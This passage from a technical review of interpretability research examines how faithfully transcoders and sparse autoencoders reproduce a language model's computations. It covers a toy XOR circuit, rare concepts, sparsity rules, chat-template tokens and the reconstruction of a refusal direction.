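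A similarity of 0.3 between the transcoder's Jacobian and the true one is low, but the target should be below 1. Olah expects that neurons that each serve several concepts add small, irrelevant effects to the true Jacobian, and a good transcoder should leave these out. A transcoder's Jacobian also has limited rank, because each active feature contributes only one direction of output. The similarity covers only very small changes to an input, so it is weak evidence about text far from the training data.

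Olah also tried adding the difference between the two Jacobians to the training loss. In the toy model this removed the datapoint feature, although the three correct features remained slightly rotated. The full calculation would take too much computation for a real model, so he estimated the difference by multiplying both Jacobians by random vectors. Features with large weights that are barely active can partly defeat the Jacobian penalty, because they change the Jacobian but add little to the sparsity penalty.

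Olah argues that a transcoder must match the original model after every layer, which limits how much its mechanism can differ from the model's. Similarly, two sorting programs that hold the same data in memory after every step are probably running the same algorithm. The argument is weaker for cross-layer transcoders (CLTs), which must also match every layer's output but can compute a later layer's output from features at an earlier layer.

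### A circuit with a missing step

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) demonstrates the problem in a two-layer network whose weights the researchers set by hand. The network takes four inputs, each $+1$ or $-1$, and computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR is true if the two inputs differ. The first layer compares the inputs within each pair:

$$e = \text{ReLU}(a - b - 1), \quad f = \text{ReLU}(b - a - 1), \quad g = \text{ReLU}(c - d - 1), \quad h = \text{ReLU}(d - c - 1)$$

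The second layer combines the results:

$$i = \text{ReLU}(e + f + g + h - 1)$$

If $a$ and $b$ differ, either $e$ or $f$ is 1. Otherwise both are 0. The same holds for $c$ and $d$ with $g$ and $h$. The sum $e + f + g + h$ is 2 on the four inputs where both pairs differ, 1 on the eight inputs where only one pair differs, and 0 on the remaining four. Subtracting 1 gives $i = 1$ when both pairs differ and $i = 0$ otherwise.

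A CLT and a set of PLTs, trained on all 16 inputs, both reconstructed every output perfectly. The PLT for the second layer read $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$, as the real layer does. With enough pressure towards sparsity, the CLT used no second-layer features. Its eight working features were all in the first layer and acted as a lookup table. Four each activated on one of the four input combinations that make the whole expression true, and wrote the outputs of both layers directly. The other four each activated on a pair of equal inputs and cancelled the intermediate values for that pair.

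A simpler table, built by hand for illustration and not taken from the trained weights, shows how such a shortcut can match the circuit on every training input and still fail elsewhere. It has four units, one for each combination of signs:

$$T = \sum_{s_1 = \pm 1} \; \sum_{s_2 = \pm 1} \text{ReLU}\big(s_1 (a - b) + s_2 (c - d) - 3\big)$$

On the training inputs, $a - b$ is 2 or $-2$ when $a$ and $b$ differ and 0 when they are equal, and the same is true of $c - d$.

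- **Both pairs differ.** One unit has the signs that turn both differences positive, so it outputs $2 + 2 - 3 = 1$. The other three have a negative total and output 0, so $T = 1$.
- **One pair differs.** The largest total is $2 + 0 - 3 = -1$, so every unit outputs 0 and $T = 0$.
- **Neither pair differs.** Every total is $-3$, so $T = 0$.

The table therefore equals the circuit on all 16 inputs. Now take an input outside the training set, $a = 3$, $b = -3$, $c = d = 1$. The true circuit gives

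$$e = \text{ReLU}(6 - 1) = 5, \quad f = g = h = 0, \quad i = \text{ReLU}(5 - 1) = 4$$

In the table, $a - b = 6$ and $c - d = 0$. The two units with $s_1 = +1$ each output $6 - 3 = 3$, and the two with $s_1 = -1$ output 0, so $T = 6$. The disagreement depends on the input:

| $a, b, c, d$ | True circuit | Lookup table |
|---|---|---|
| 1, −1, 1, −1 (training input) | 1 | 1 |
| 1.1, −1.1, 1, 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
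| 2, −2, 1, 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3, −3, 1, 1 | 4 | 6 |

Changing two of the inputs by 10% is enough to make the table's output differ from that of the computation it replaces, and drifted activations could easily cause a change of that size. The two outputs also happen to match at $a = 2$, $b = -2$, so a researcher who tested only that new input would wrongly conclude that the table generalises.

Changing the network's internal state also reveals the shortcut. On the training input $1, -1, 1, -1$, the first layer produces $e = 1$ and $g = 1$. If a researcher deletes $e$ before the second layer reads it, the true circuit outputs $\text{ReLU}(1 - 1) = 0$. The table never uses $e$, so it still outputs 1.

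Because of the sparsity penalty, a CLT can often reduce its loss by doing later computation in early features. The penalty on a feature grows with the length of all its decoder vectors concatenated into one. A feature that writes a vector of length 1 to each of two layers has a concatenated length of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$, while two separate features writing the same vectors have lengths that add up to 2. Over 16 layers, the single feature has a length of 4, and the separate features have a total length of 16. The tanh function in the penalty usually reduces the added penalty for extra decoders even further.

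One proposed fix is to penalize each layer's decoder vector separately. Its proposers had not yet tested it, but someone who had tried a version of it on cross-layer transcoders for Alibaba's Qwen 3 models reported little change in how active features were spread across the layers.

There is some evidence of the same shift towards early layers in real models. In CLTs trained on GPT2-small, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while PLTs trained in the same way had similar numbers across layers. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all the contributions to the top prediction in the CLT's graphs came from the first two layers, while in the PLT's graphs they built up steadily with depth. The two kinds of transcoder also led to different explanations of how the model recites a memorised software licence.

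This evidence is weaker than the toy model's, because nobody knows the true circuits. The Gemma CLT and PLT came from different projects, so differences in training may explain part of the contrast. CLTs are also meant to merge a signal that several layers amplify into one early feature, so some of the shift is intended. In preliminary work on two open-source CLTs, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that the more a feature writes to later layers, the less it resembles any single neuron, with correlations between $-0.59$ and $-0.93$. They take this as a sign that the cross-layer connections may not reflect the original model's computation.

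### Simplified models on unfamiliar structures

The toy models show that a replacement can match its training data and fail elsewhere, but they don't show how often this happens when researchers simplify a trained language model. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested this for attention in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*. They did not use transcoders, so their results are evidence of the general risk but don't show how large it is for MLP replacements.

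The first experiment used sequences of nested brackets, such as `{[]}()`, with 20 types of bracket and up to ten levels of nesting. Two-layer transformers were trained on 200,000 sequences to predict the next bracket, then scored on closing brackets at least ten positions after the matching opening bracket. One test set used familiar patterns of opening and closing with different bracket types. Others had new patterns or deeper nesting. The original models were nearly perfect on new patterns and about 75% accurate on deeper nesting.

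Friedman and colleagues then simplified the second attention layer. An attention layer compares vectors called queries and keys to determine which earlier tokens to read. In one version, they kept only the few directions along which these vectors varied most on 1,000 training sequences. In another, they grouped the vectors into clusters and replaced each with its cluster's centre. With as few as four directions, the simplified model made almost the same predictions as the original on familiar patterns. On new patterns, the original was still nearly perfect, but the simplified model's predictions differed considerably from the original's. A researcher who studied only the simplified model would have underestimated how well the original generalises.

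Another simplification made the model attend only to the highest-scoring token, whereas the original spreads its attention over several. The simplified model approximated the original faithfully on every test set except deeper nesting, where it was slightly more accurate. A researcher relying on it would instead have overestimated the original's accuracy there.

In the second experiment, Friedman and colleagues trained four-layer transformers to predict the next character in Java functions, then tested them on more deeply nested Java and on JavaScript, PHP and Go. They simplified one attention head at a time and measured how often the prediction stayed the same, counting only characters that the original model predicted correctly. Agreement was consistently higher on Java than on the languages the model had not seen, but deeper nesting in Java made no visible difference. Friedman and colleagues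 suggest that human-written code contains other clues to the correct bracket, which make the model less dependent on any one head.

The gap varied a lot by character type. It was small for spaces and Java keywords, and larger for closing brackets and names that had appeared earlier in the function. For repeated names, simplifying one head reduced agreement to 75% on Java and as little as 61% on an unseen language. The head appears to be an *induction head*, which copies what followed an earlier occurrence of the same text. An average over all characters would hide most of this loss.

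Friedman and colleagues offer two explanations. The simplification may be fitted to data that lacks the relevant cases, in which case more varied data would help. Or a feature may matter for generalisation but account for little of the variation between vectors, so a method that keeps the largest variations discards it even when the data contains it. Transcoders could have both problems, because reconstruction error does not depend on which directions later layers use. Broader training data might therefore not fully solve this.

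### Whether faithfulness means more than agreement on new inputs

The bracket experiments judge a simplified model by its predictions on new inputs. Some researchers think faithfulness should mean only this. A commenter on an early online version of the XOR network work thought faithfulness was about out-of-distribution generalisation, and asked for inputs outside the original 16 on which the CLT and the true circuit gave very different outputs. The commenter later declined to argue over definitions, but said that unfaithfulness matters only if it makes circuits predict the wrong behaviour on new inputs.

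Georg Lange, who trained the CLTs on the toy network, agreed that a faithful replacement should behave like the original on other data, but said faithfulness is a stronger claim than matching outputs. Two models could both multiply any numbers perfectly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school, yet an explanation of how one works would be wrong for the other. Another commenter asked whether a missing layer matters if one layer can do the whole job. Lange replied that a CLT is meant to show how the original model solved the task, and that the original used two steps.

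In the XOR network, the commenter's test works. The hand-built table gives 6 where the true circuit gives 4, and adding more units would not remove every such error. A ReLU unit's output bends along a straight boundary that never ends, but some of the true circuit's bends stop where a first-layer unit switches off. So no finite single layer of ReLU units can match the circuit on all real-valued inputs, although a large one could come close over a limited range. In the multiplication example, Lange is right that no test of outputs would distinguish the two models.

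The two positions are closer if "new inputs" includes changes to a model's internal activations. Deleting $e$ gives the second layer a vector that the network never produces on its 16 inputs, and the true circuit and the lookup table give different outputs for it. The same approach would work for multiplication. Adding 1 to the running total halfway through repeated addition makes the answer 1 too large, while the school method has no running total to change.

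A researcher who only wants to predict a model's answers can rely on agreement between outputs, provided the test covers the kinds of input that matter. A researcher who wants to know whether the model works out an intermediate result or recalls a memorised answer also has to change the supposed intermediate result and see whether the answer changes.

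## Variation within a text: rare tokens, memorised passages and position

A transcoder can also fail on ordinary text like its training data. Within a single paragraph, it may reproduce the MLP's output closely at one token and miss most of it at the next. Much of this variation depends on how common the token's concepts are, but the sparsity rule and the token's position in the text also matter.

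### Rare concepts

A transcoder has a fixed number of features, and training tends to use them where they lower the average loss most. If a concept occurs on a share $f$ of tokens, a feature that cuts the squared error by $\Delta$ on each of them lowers the average error by $f \times \Delta$. To lower the average error equally, a feature for a concept that occurs on one token in a million has to reduce the error per occurrence a hundred times as much as a feature for one that occurs on one token in 10,000. Few would, so rare concepts tend not to get a feature.

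As a rough model, suppose that every feature saves the same amount of error each time it fires, and that the $r$-th most common concept has a frequency proportional to $1/r$, as is roughly true of words. A transcoder with $M$ features then covers the $M$ most common concepts, the rarest of which has a frequency proportional to $1/M$. If 262,000 features were enough to cover concepts that occur once in a million tokens, covering those that occur once in 100 million would take about 26 million features.

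The best evidence for this comes from SAEs. In 2024, Anthropic researchers trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet and found that rarer concepts generally needed larger dictionaries before an SAE had features for them. The model could list every London borough, but an SAE with 34 million features had features for only about 60% of them. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) describes the same pattern for chemical elements, cities, animals and foods.

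No team appears to have published the same curve for transcoders, but Ameisen and colleagues give dictionary size as one reason their CLTs leave part of the model's computation unexplained.

A missing feature usually causes a partial error. A transcoder without a feature for the borough of Barnet might still activate one for places in London. Suppose the MLP's output on the token is $(4, 3)$, where $(4, 0)$ is common to all London places and $(0, 3)$ is specific to Barnet. If the transcoder reproduces only $(4, 0)$, it misses 9 of the 25 units of squared length, or 36%. An attribution graph would show the feature for places in London, and the error node would contain the part of the output specific to Barnet.

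Training length also limits how well a transcoder can learn rare concepts. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained their JumpReLU transcoders on 400 million tokens, in batches of about 33,000. A concept that occurs once in 100 million tokens would appear in about four of the roughly 12,000 training steps, however many features the transcoder had.

Making a dictionary larger also captures fewer additional rare concepts than the simple model predicts, because some of the new features represent finer versions of concepts that already have a feature. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all twelve. The features became less general as the CLTs grew.

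Other new features do very little. In Shabalin and Piotrowski's million-feature JumpReLU transcoder, 66% of the features that weren't copies of individual neurons ended training with decoder vectors close to zero. Their TopK transcoders kept nearly all of their features in use, but widening them from about 256,000 features to a million added only about 1,600 features that recurred in a second training run. If the extra features had captured real but rare concepts, more of them should have recurred. This test may be too strict for rare concepts, though, because a feature trained on a handful of examples could point in a somewhat different direction each time.

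### Common word pairs

Word pairs such as "social security" and "prime factors" are a useful contrast because each is a specific but fairly common concept. Shabalin and Piotrowski took 1,500 such pairs, whose words appeared together far more often than chance would predict, from a billion-token sample of web text. Every pair occurred at least 3,000 times. At that rate, a pair would occur at least 1,200 times in 400 million training tokens, compared with about four times for the rare concept above.

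For each word pair, researchers built a set of 3,200 passages, half containing both words and half containing only one of them. They picked the single feature from the model's first six layers that best separated the two halves, then found the passage of web text on which it fired most strongly. With Google's Gemma Scope transcoders for Gemma 3 4B, this passage contained the target pair for 75.6% of pairs. With the model's own neurons, the figure was 0%.

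Frequency alone does not produce such features. On Qwen 3 4B, an ordinary TopK transcoder had a match for only 2.6% of pairs, while one of the same size trained with a *Matryoshka* objective had a match for 21.7%. In Matryoshka training, randomly chosen initial portions of the dictionary must also reconstruct the output on their own. This encourages the earliest features to learn general patterns, which may let later ones specialise. The two Qwen transcoders separated the passages about equally well, so Shabalin and Piotrowski attribute the gap to the training method. The much larger gap between Gemma and Qwen is harder to interpret because the models, sparsity rules and training data all differ.

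The score for separating passages does not show most of this. The neurons averaged 0.988, where 1 is perfect, even though almost none responded specifically to a pair. Looking at each feature's strongest example is a better test of whether a dedicated feature exists, but it relies on only one passage. It also does not measure how accurately the transcoder reproduces the MLP's output on the pair. A dedicated feature should improve that accuracy, but Shabalin and Piotrowski did not test whether it does.

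### How many features each token gets

A published L0 is the average number of active features per token, and the sparsity rule determines how much that number can vary between tokens. TopK gives every token exactly $k$ features. BatchTopK keeps the strongest activations across a batch of tokens, so the average is $k$ but one token can have many more than another. JumpReLU uses learned thresholds and does not fix the number of active features per token or per batch.

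The following example shows which tokens are reconstructed less accurately under each rule. Each MLP output is a sum of perpendicular features of length 1, the layer's average output is zero, and the encoder computes every activation correctly. Leaving out a feature with activation $a$ then adds $a^2$ to the squared error.

| Token | Feature activations | Missed by TopK ($k = 2$) | Missed by BatchTopK (average of 2) |
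|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 9, 1 | 0% | 1% |
| Crowded | 6, 5, 4, 3 | 29% | 0% |
| Faint | 2, 1.5, 1 | 14% | 45% |
| All three, pooled | | 15% | 2% |

TopK does badly on the crowded token, which needs four features and gets two. It also uses a feature on the simple token's weak second activation, which makes little difference. BatchTopK moves that feature, and one from the faint token, to the crowded token. This cuts the pooled error from 15% to 2% but more than triples the faint token's error.

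JumpReLU makes the same choices here if its threshold is between 1.5 and 2. One common version of its loss charges a fixed cost $\lambda$ for every active feature. Keeping a feature saves $a^2$ of squared error, so it is worth the cost only if

$$a^2 > \lambda, \quad \text{that is,} \quad a > \sqrt{\lambda}$$

With $\lambda = 3.24$, the threshold is 1.8. Real JumpReLU transcoders learn a separate threshold for each feature, so training can lower the threshold of a feature whose weak activations matter. But each threshold is the same for every token. If a later token has activations of 1.4, 1.2 and 1.1, JumpReLU with a threshold of 1.8 activates no features and misses the whole output, while TopK keeps two features and misses 26%.

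Under BatchTopK, the result for that token would depend on the other tokens in the batch, which complicates the study of a single prompt. The usual solution is a fixed threshold after training, but the transcoder then has the same weakness as JumpReLU.

Real features overlap and real encoders make mistakes, so the differences may be less clear in practice. No one appears to have compared the rules token by token on the same layer of a language model. Shabalin and Piotrowski did find that in Qwen 3, the activation a neuron needs to rank among the strongest in its layer grows about tenfold from the early layers to the late ones. A single threshold that suited the late layers would therefore leave very few neurons active in the early ones.

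A researcher can find out which problem a JumpReLU transcoder has by plotting each token's normalised error against its number of active features. Starved tokens should have few active features and high error. With TopK, every token has the same number of active features, so the researcher would have to look at the strongest activations that TopK discarded. If several are nearly as strong as the ones it kept, the token probably needed more than $k$ features.

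### Error that larger dictionaries don't remove

In experiments, large and small SAEs reconstruct the same tokens poorly. This suggests that a researcher who finds a high error at an important token often won't reduce it much by switching to a larger transcoder.

Engels and colleagues ran 300 passages of 1,024 tokens through Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and reconstructed the models' internal vectors with public SAEs. They recorded the error vector, which is the difference between the model's vector and its reconstruction, on about 247,000 tokens.

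They then trained a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the model vector's coordinates, to predict the squared length of the error on each token. Across SAEs of different sizes and sparsities, the probe explained 70% to 95% of the variation between tokens it had not trained on. It did worse in the first few layers and the last few. Simpler predictors, such as the number of active features or the length of the model's vector, were much less accurate, though in the first few layers the token's identity alone was a better predictor than the probe.

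The errors of small SAEs also predicted those of larger ones. Engels and colleagues multiplied the small SAE's squared error on every token by one constant, chosen to best fit the larger SAE's errors. If the constant is 0.8 and the small SAE has squared errors of 10 and 50 on two tokens, the predicted errors for the larger SAE are 8 and 40. These predictions were accurate overall, but less so the more the two SAEs differed in size. The errors are not scaled by vector length, so some of the agreement may arise because tokens with long vectors tend to have large errors in any SAE.

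To explain the pattern, Engels and colleagues model the vector $x$ as a sum of true features $y_i$ with weights $w_i$, plus a dense part that no small set of features can capture. An SAE with $m$ features learns approximate versions, $\hat{w}_i \hat{y}_i$, of the $m$ most common ones. Its error is then

$$x - \text{SAE}(x) = \sum_{i > m} w_i y_i \;+\; \sum_{i \le m} \left( w_i y_i - \hat{w}_i \hat{y}_i \right) \;+\; \text{dense part}$$

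The first sum contains the features that the SAE has not learned, and it shrinks as the dictionary grows. The second contains the SAE's mistakes on the features it has learned. If these mistakes and the dense part stay about the same size, they make up most of the error in a large enough SAE, and adding more features hardly changes which tokens are hard to reconstruct.

The data fit this account fairly well. A linear map from $x$ to the error vector itself explained 15% to 72% of the error, depending on the SAE. Engels and colleagues call the rest *nonlinear error*. In the middle layers of both Gemma models, nonlinear error remained a roughly constant share of the variance of $x$ as the SAEs grew at fixed L0. In other layers, that share fell somewhat. Extending the trends for the middle layer of Gemma 2 9B suggests that some linear error would also remain in very large SAEs.

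Engels and colleagues suspect that the nonlinear error comes mostly from mistakes on learned features. To test this, they replaced the model's vectors with an SAE's output, so that they knew every true feature, and added noise. Noise added to the reconstruction, which imitates mistakes, had a correlation of 0.90 with their estimate of the mistakes. Noise added to the vectors, which imitates the dense part, had a correlation of 0.98 with their estimate of the dense part. The same method did not work on sums of random vectors, so this interpretation is still uncertain.

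The nonlinear error is also hard to remove. Choosing the active features with a slower search algorithm instead of the encoder cut the SAEs' total error by 3% to 5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. Both the linear and nonlinear parts affect the model's predictions, since adding back either one alone recovered lost accuracy roughly in proportion to its size.

These results may not carry over to transcoders, which have a different training target. Ameisen and colleagues found that their replacement models matched the original model's top token more often as their CLTs grew, but that average does not show whether the same prompts kept failing. A team with transcoders of several sizes for the same layer could easily test this by computing the normalised error of each on the same tokens and checking whether the worst tokens are the same.

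A token that is hard at one layer may be easier at another. In a 2024 experiment, researchers replaced GPT2-small's residual stream with SAE reconstructions, one layer at a time, on 1,000 questions from LAMBADA, a benchmark in which the model must supply the last word of a passage. They measured how much each replacement changed the probability of the correct word. For the same question, that probability could rise at one layer and fall at another, and the researchers found no strong pattern by question. Engels and colleagues compared SAEs within one layer and measured the size of the error instead of its effect on the answer, so the two findings don't conflict. The 2024 result is still a reason to check the error at every layer in a circuit, not only at the layer where the important token first stands out.

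### Memorised passages

One of the researchers behind the XOR network described earlier said in an online discussion of the work that CLTs fail on memorised sequences, but gave no figures. The team could not explain this failure on what should be the simplest case. Its prompts for attribution graphs included memorised texts, but it used these to measure how much each layer contributes to the prediction. It did not report how often the replacement model continued the texts correctly.

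The memorised passage the team examined most closely is the MIT License, a software licence. After the words "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", Gemma 2 2B predicts "sell" with nearly 100% probability. The PLT graph for this prediction included features that respond to lists of present-tense verbs and promote more such verbs. These features are not specific to the licence, as they fired on 11 of 20 new prompts with such lists and on none of 20 control prompts. Suppressing them changed the prediction to "selling". The team could not find a counterpart in the CLT graph. This suggests that the CLT lacked part of the computation, but it doesn't show that the CLT's replacement model predicted the wrong word.

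Frequency is one possible explanation for the remark. A licence or a famous speech may occur thousands of times in a language model's training data, enough for the model to memorise it. The transcoder's training data is usually far smaller and might contain the passage only a few times or not at all, so the transcoder would have had almost no chance to learn what the MLPs do on it. If the passage did occur often in the transcoder's data, the sparsity penalty could instead encourage a datapoint feature like Olah's, which would be accurate on the exact passage but not on variations of it.

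A researcher could test passages that the original model recites word for word, comparing top-1 agreement on each recited token with agreement on a token in ordinary text that the model predicts equally confidently. Matching on confidence matters because a model is usually very confident when it recites, and confident predictions are harder to overturn. If agreement were still lower on the recited tokens, the researcher could count how often each passage occurs in the transcoder's training data. Under the frequency explanation, the gap should be smaller for passages that occur more often.

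### The first token and the tokens after it

The first token of a text has no earlier tokens to attend to, and many language models start every text with the same special marker. In those models, the internal vectors at the first position are identical for every prompt. In GPT2-small they are also unusually large, so the researchers who tested SAEs on it left the marker out of their averages.

The input at the marker never changes, so a transcoder only needs to learn one fixed output per layer for it. If the marker was in the transcoder's training data, a single feature may be enough. If it was left out, the transcoder's output there could be badly wrong in the same way on every prompt.

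Many teams leave the first few positions out of an evaluation. This is reasonable when computing an average, but an attribution graph for a prompt still includes the first position. Attention heads often give the first token a lot of weight, so an error there can affect many later tokens. Researchers can avoid this by keeping the original MLP outputs at the first position when they run the replacement model.

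Position also matters after the first few tokens. Engels and colleagues used only tokens after position 200 of each passage, because earlier work had found that SAEs reconstruct earlier tokens more easily. One likely reason is that a token near the start has little text before it, so its vector contains less information. If the same is true of transcoders, they will score better on 128-token sequences than on later positions in long documents. Most prompts that researchers choose for circuit tracing are short, so scores on short sequences may be more relevant for that work.

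### Text longer than the training sequences

Researchers often train transcoders and SAEs on short sequences to save computation, but the language model can read much longer texts. The GPT2-small experiment also tested how its SAEs, trained on 128-token sequences, performed on longer ones. The researchers ran them on 100,000 tokens of web text in sequences of 1,024 tokens, the longest that GPT2-small accepts. At each position, they measured the number of active features, the squared reconstruction error and the rise in the model's next-token loss when one layer's SAE reconstruction replaced the real vector.

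Up to position 128, all three measures looked normal. Beyond that, the SAEs used many more features but reconstructed the vectors less accurately, and the model's predictions got worse. The early layers were affected most. The first layer's SAE was reliable only up to about the training length, while the last layer's was reliable until about position 200. At this sequence length, 100,000 tokens is only about 98 sequences, so each position's average comes from one token per sequence. That is a small sample for a precise estimate, but the change was too large to be noise.

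The vectors at late positions were slightly shorter than those at early ones, so unusually large inputs can't explain the failure. GPT2-small's position encoding could explain some of it. The model adds a different learned vector to each token depending on its position, and the SAEs had never seen the vectors for positions after 128. One of the researchers thought this accounted for most of the first layer's errors, but doubted that it explained the errors in later layers, where the position vector is a small part of a much larger sum. A commenter suggested testing this by giving the first-layer SAE only the token's own vector and adding the position vector back afterwards, but nobody in the discussion reported running the test.

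Newer models such as Gemma, Llama and Qwen encode position inside the attention calculation instead of adding position vectors to the residual stream. If the position vectors were the main cause, transcoders for these models might perform better on long texts. But other causes could still apply, because a token late in a long document has far more text before it than any token in a 128-token sequence.

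Nobody appears to have published measurements of transcoder fidelity by position in 2025 or 2026. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained their own transcoders on sequences of 128 tokens and used 64 sequences of the same length in their Jacobian test, so their results provide little evidence about longer texts.

Before tracing a circuit in a 600-token prompt with a transcoder like this, a researcher could plot the median normalised error at each position across a few hundred ordinary texts of the same length. A steady rise after position 128 would suggest that the training sequences were too short for this prompt. If the curve is flat but the error is high at the token of interest, the token itself is the more likely cause, for example because its concept is rare.

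## Variation between domains: chat, reasoning and obfuscated text

The errors described so far occur on particular tokens in otherwise ordinary text. A transcoder can also do worse on a whole kind of text, such as conversations with a chatbot. Most of the measurements below come from SAEs, so they are only a rough guide to how large the problem is for transcoders.

### Template tokens

A base model has only learned to continue text. Developers turn it into a chat model by training it further on conversations laid out in a fixed template. Special tokens mark where the user's message starts and ends and where the assistant's reply begins. These tokens almost never occur on web pages, so a dictionary (the set of features in a transcoder or SAE) trained on raw web text has little chance to learn what the model does on them.

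By the last template token before the reply, the model has processed the whole request and must predict the reply's first word. Researchers who study refusals therefore often examine the model's vectors there, and an attribution graph for that first word explains the prediction made at this token. An average fidelity score on raw web text does not measure fidelity there.

Some teams wrap web text in the chat template, as if each page were a user's message. The dictionary then trains on many template tokens, but the text between them is still web text. The dictionary can therefore learn the template without learning how the model handles questions, instructions or refusals.

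### From a base model to its chat version

Training a new dictionary for every chat model is expensive, so researchers would like to reuse one trained on the base model. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) tested this on three pairs of models in *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*. For each pair, they trained an SAE on the residual stream at a middle layer of each model, then ran each SAE on the other model. They used text from the Pile throughout, without a chat template, so only the model varied.

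Here are the results on the chat models. The last column is the rise in next-token loss when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real vector.

| Chat model | SAE trained on | Active features per token | Normalised error | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Chat model | 101 | 31% | 0.08 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Base model | 126 | 39% | 0.10 |
| Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat | Chat model | 27 | 24% | 0.43 |
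| Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat | Base model | 18 | 41% | 0.24 |
| Gemma v1 2B IT | Chat model | 60 | 21% | 0.06 |
| Gemma v1 2B IT | Base model | 219 | about 1,600% | 6.99 |

On Mistral, the base SAE did almost as well as the chat SAE on loss and somewhat worse on reconstruction. On Qwen, the base SAE had a much higher reconstruction error but harmed the model's predictions less, another case where the two measures rank the SAEs differently. On Gemma, the base SAE failed completely, with a reconstruction error of 1,600%, sixteen times the error from always outputting the layer's average vector.

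The researchers attribute the Gemma result to the model's weights, which differ far more between the base and chat versions than those of other fine-tuned models. Whether a dictionary can be reused therefore depends on how much fine-tuning changed the model, which a team can check before running any SAE.

These figures exclude tokens with unusually long vectors, which were less than 1% of tokens in every model. Many were start-of-text markers, but in Mistral-7B-Instruct 46% were newlines. An SAE trained on one version of a model reconstructed these vectors very badly in the other version. Including them raised the base SAE's mean squared error on Mistral-7B-Instruct from about 1,300 to about 724,000, which implies that roughly 0.2% of the tokens produced more than 99% of the error. Chat templates often contain newlines, so a prompt in chat format may have several such tokens.

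A little extra training can fix this. Kissane and colleagues trained the base Mistral SAE on the chat model's vectors for a further 5 million tokens, compared with 800 million for training an SAE from scratch. With the long vectors included, the retrained SAE had an error of 35% and a rise in loss of 0.11, against 31% and 0.08 for the chat model's own SAE, and it used fewer features. They did not check whether its features were as easy to interpret. The extra training also used Pile text, so it adapted the SAE to the new model but not to conversations.

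### From web text to replies

The team then tested its Mistral SAEs on text written by a chat model. Mistral-7B-Instruct answered about 50 instructions from Alpaca, a public instruction dataset, always choosing the most likely next token. On these replies, the chat model's own SAE had a normalised error of 46%, compared with 31% on the Pile, even though the number of active features per token rose from 101 to 168. The increase in loss grew from 0.08 to 0.30.

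The base SAE did only slightly worse on the same replies, with an error of 50% and a rise in loss of 0.33. For Mistral, the change of text raised the error more than the change of model did. Moving from web text to replies added 15 percentage points to the chat SAE's error, while using the base SAE instead of the chat SAE on the replies added 5 points.

The loss figures are hard to compare directly because the model starts with a much lower loss on its own replies (0.16) than on the Pile (1.70). Its loss on the replies is low because it picked every token itself, so an SAE can hardly improve those predictions and can easily make them worse. Reconstruction error and feature count do not have this problem, and both show the same pattern.

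The loss is not a useful measure of fidelity on user messages. Developers do not train chat models to predict what users write, so a distorted model can by chance predict it better than the original model. On Qwen's chat model, the base SAE lowered the loss on user messages by 0.51 even though it failed to explain 45% of the variance.

### Training on conversations

A follow-up from the same group, *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, held the model fixed and changed the SAEs' training text. The researchers trained two SAEs on the middle layer of Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, with the same width, settings and number of tokens (400 million). One trained on the Pile and the other on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Both datasets were in Qwen's chat template, so both SAEs saw the template tokens during training. The researchers then ran each SAE on both kinds of text.

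| SAE trained on | Error on conversations | Error on the Pile | Rise in loss on conversations | Rise in loss on the Pile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 19% | 26% | 0.39 | 0.62 |
| The Pile | 25% | 19% | 0.50 | 0.28 |

Training on conversations reduced the error on conversations by about 6 percentage points but increased it on web text by about 7. On conversations, the chat-trained SAE increased the model's loss by about a fifth less than the Pile SAE did, but on the Pile it increased the loss by more than twice as much. Each SAE used more features on unfamiliar text than on the kind it was trained on (75 against 63 for the Pile SAE), and still reconstructed the unfamiliar text less accurately.

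The differences in error look modest, but they conceal a large gap in one important concept. The researchers computed a *refusal direction*, which is the difference between the model's average vector on harmful instructions and its average on harmless ones, taken at the last token before the reply:

$$r = \mathbb{E}_{\text{harmful}}[x] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{harmless}}[x], \qquad \hat{r} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{harmful}}[\text{SAE}(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{harmless}}[\text{SAE}(x)]$$

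If an SAE captures what separates the two kinds of request, $\hat{r}$ should be close to $r$. The chat-trained SAE came much closer than the Pile SAE, in both direction and length, and did so with far fewer features. The Pile SAE needed more than 32 features to approximate $r$ better than a single feature from the chat-trained SAE.

The chat-trained SAE's best single feature fired on the template tokens at the end of harmful requests, just before a refusal. The Pile SAE lacked this feature, and its closest one fired on words to do with harm, such as "terrorists", wherever they appeared. The researchers suggest that harmful requests are rare in the Pile while text that mentions harm is common, so an SAE with only about 32,000 features learned a feature for the common concept instead. This is another case of the rare-concept problem, except that here the concept is rare only in the training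 text and may be frequent in the conversations that researchers want to explain.

Two more SAEs, trained on the base version of Qwen, separated the effect of the training data from that of the model. An SAE trained on the base model with conversations reconstructed the chat model's refusal direction better than an SAE trained on the chat model with the Pile. The choice of training data mattered more than the choice of model, as it had for Mistral.

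The study used one model with half a billion parameters and one SAE per dataset, so some of the differences could come from chance in training. It did not test a mixture of the two datasets. The researchers suggest two ways to get good results on both kinds of text, very wide SAEs trained on diverse data or further training for each domain that takes little compute, but left both for later work.

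### What the transcoder releases report

Ameisen and colleagues trained their largest CLT for the 18-layer model on about 3 billion tokens of pre-training text, and their largest Haiku CLT on about 16 billion tokens of mixed pre-training and fine-tuning data. They do not report the proportions.

The share of fine-tuning data in the training mix affects how often a chat concept appears, and so how likely it is to get a feature. A concept that occurs on one in 1,000 fine-tuning tokens and nowhere else occurs on one in 10,000 training tokens if fine-tuning data makes up a tenth of the mix, and on one in 100,000 if it makes up a hundredth. The Haiku CLT learned "harmful request" features, which take input from features for many specific kinds of harm, so its share of fine-tuning data was large enough for that concept.

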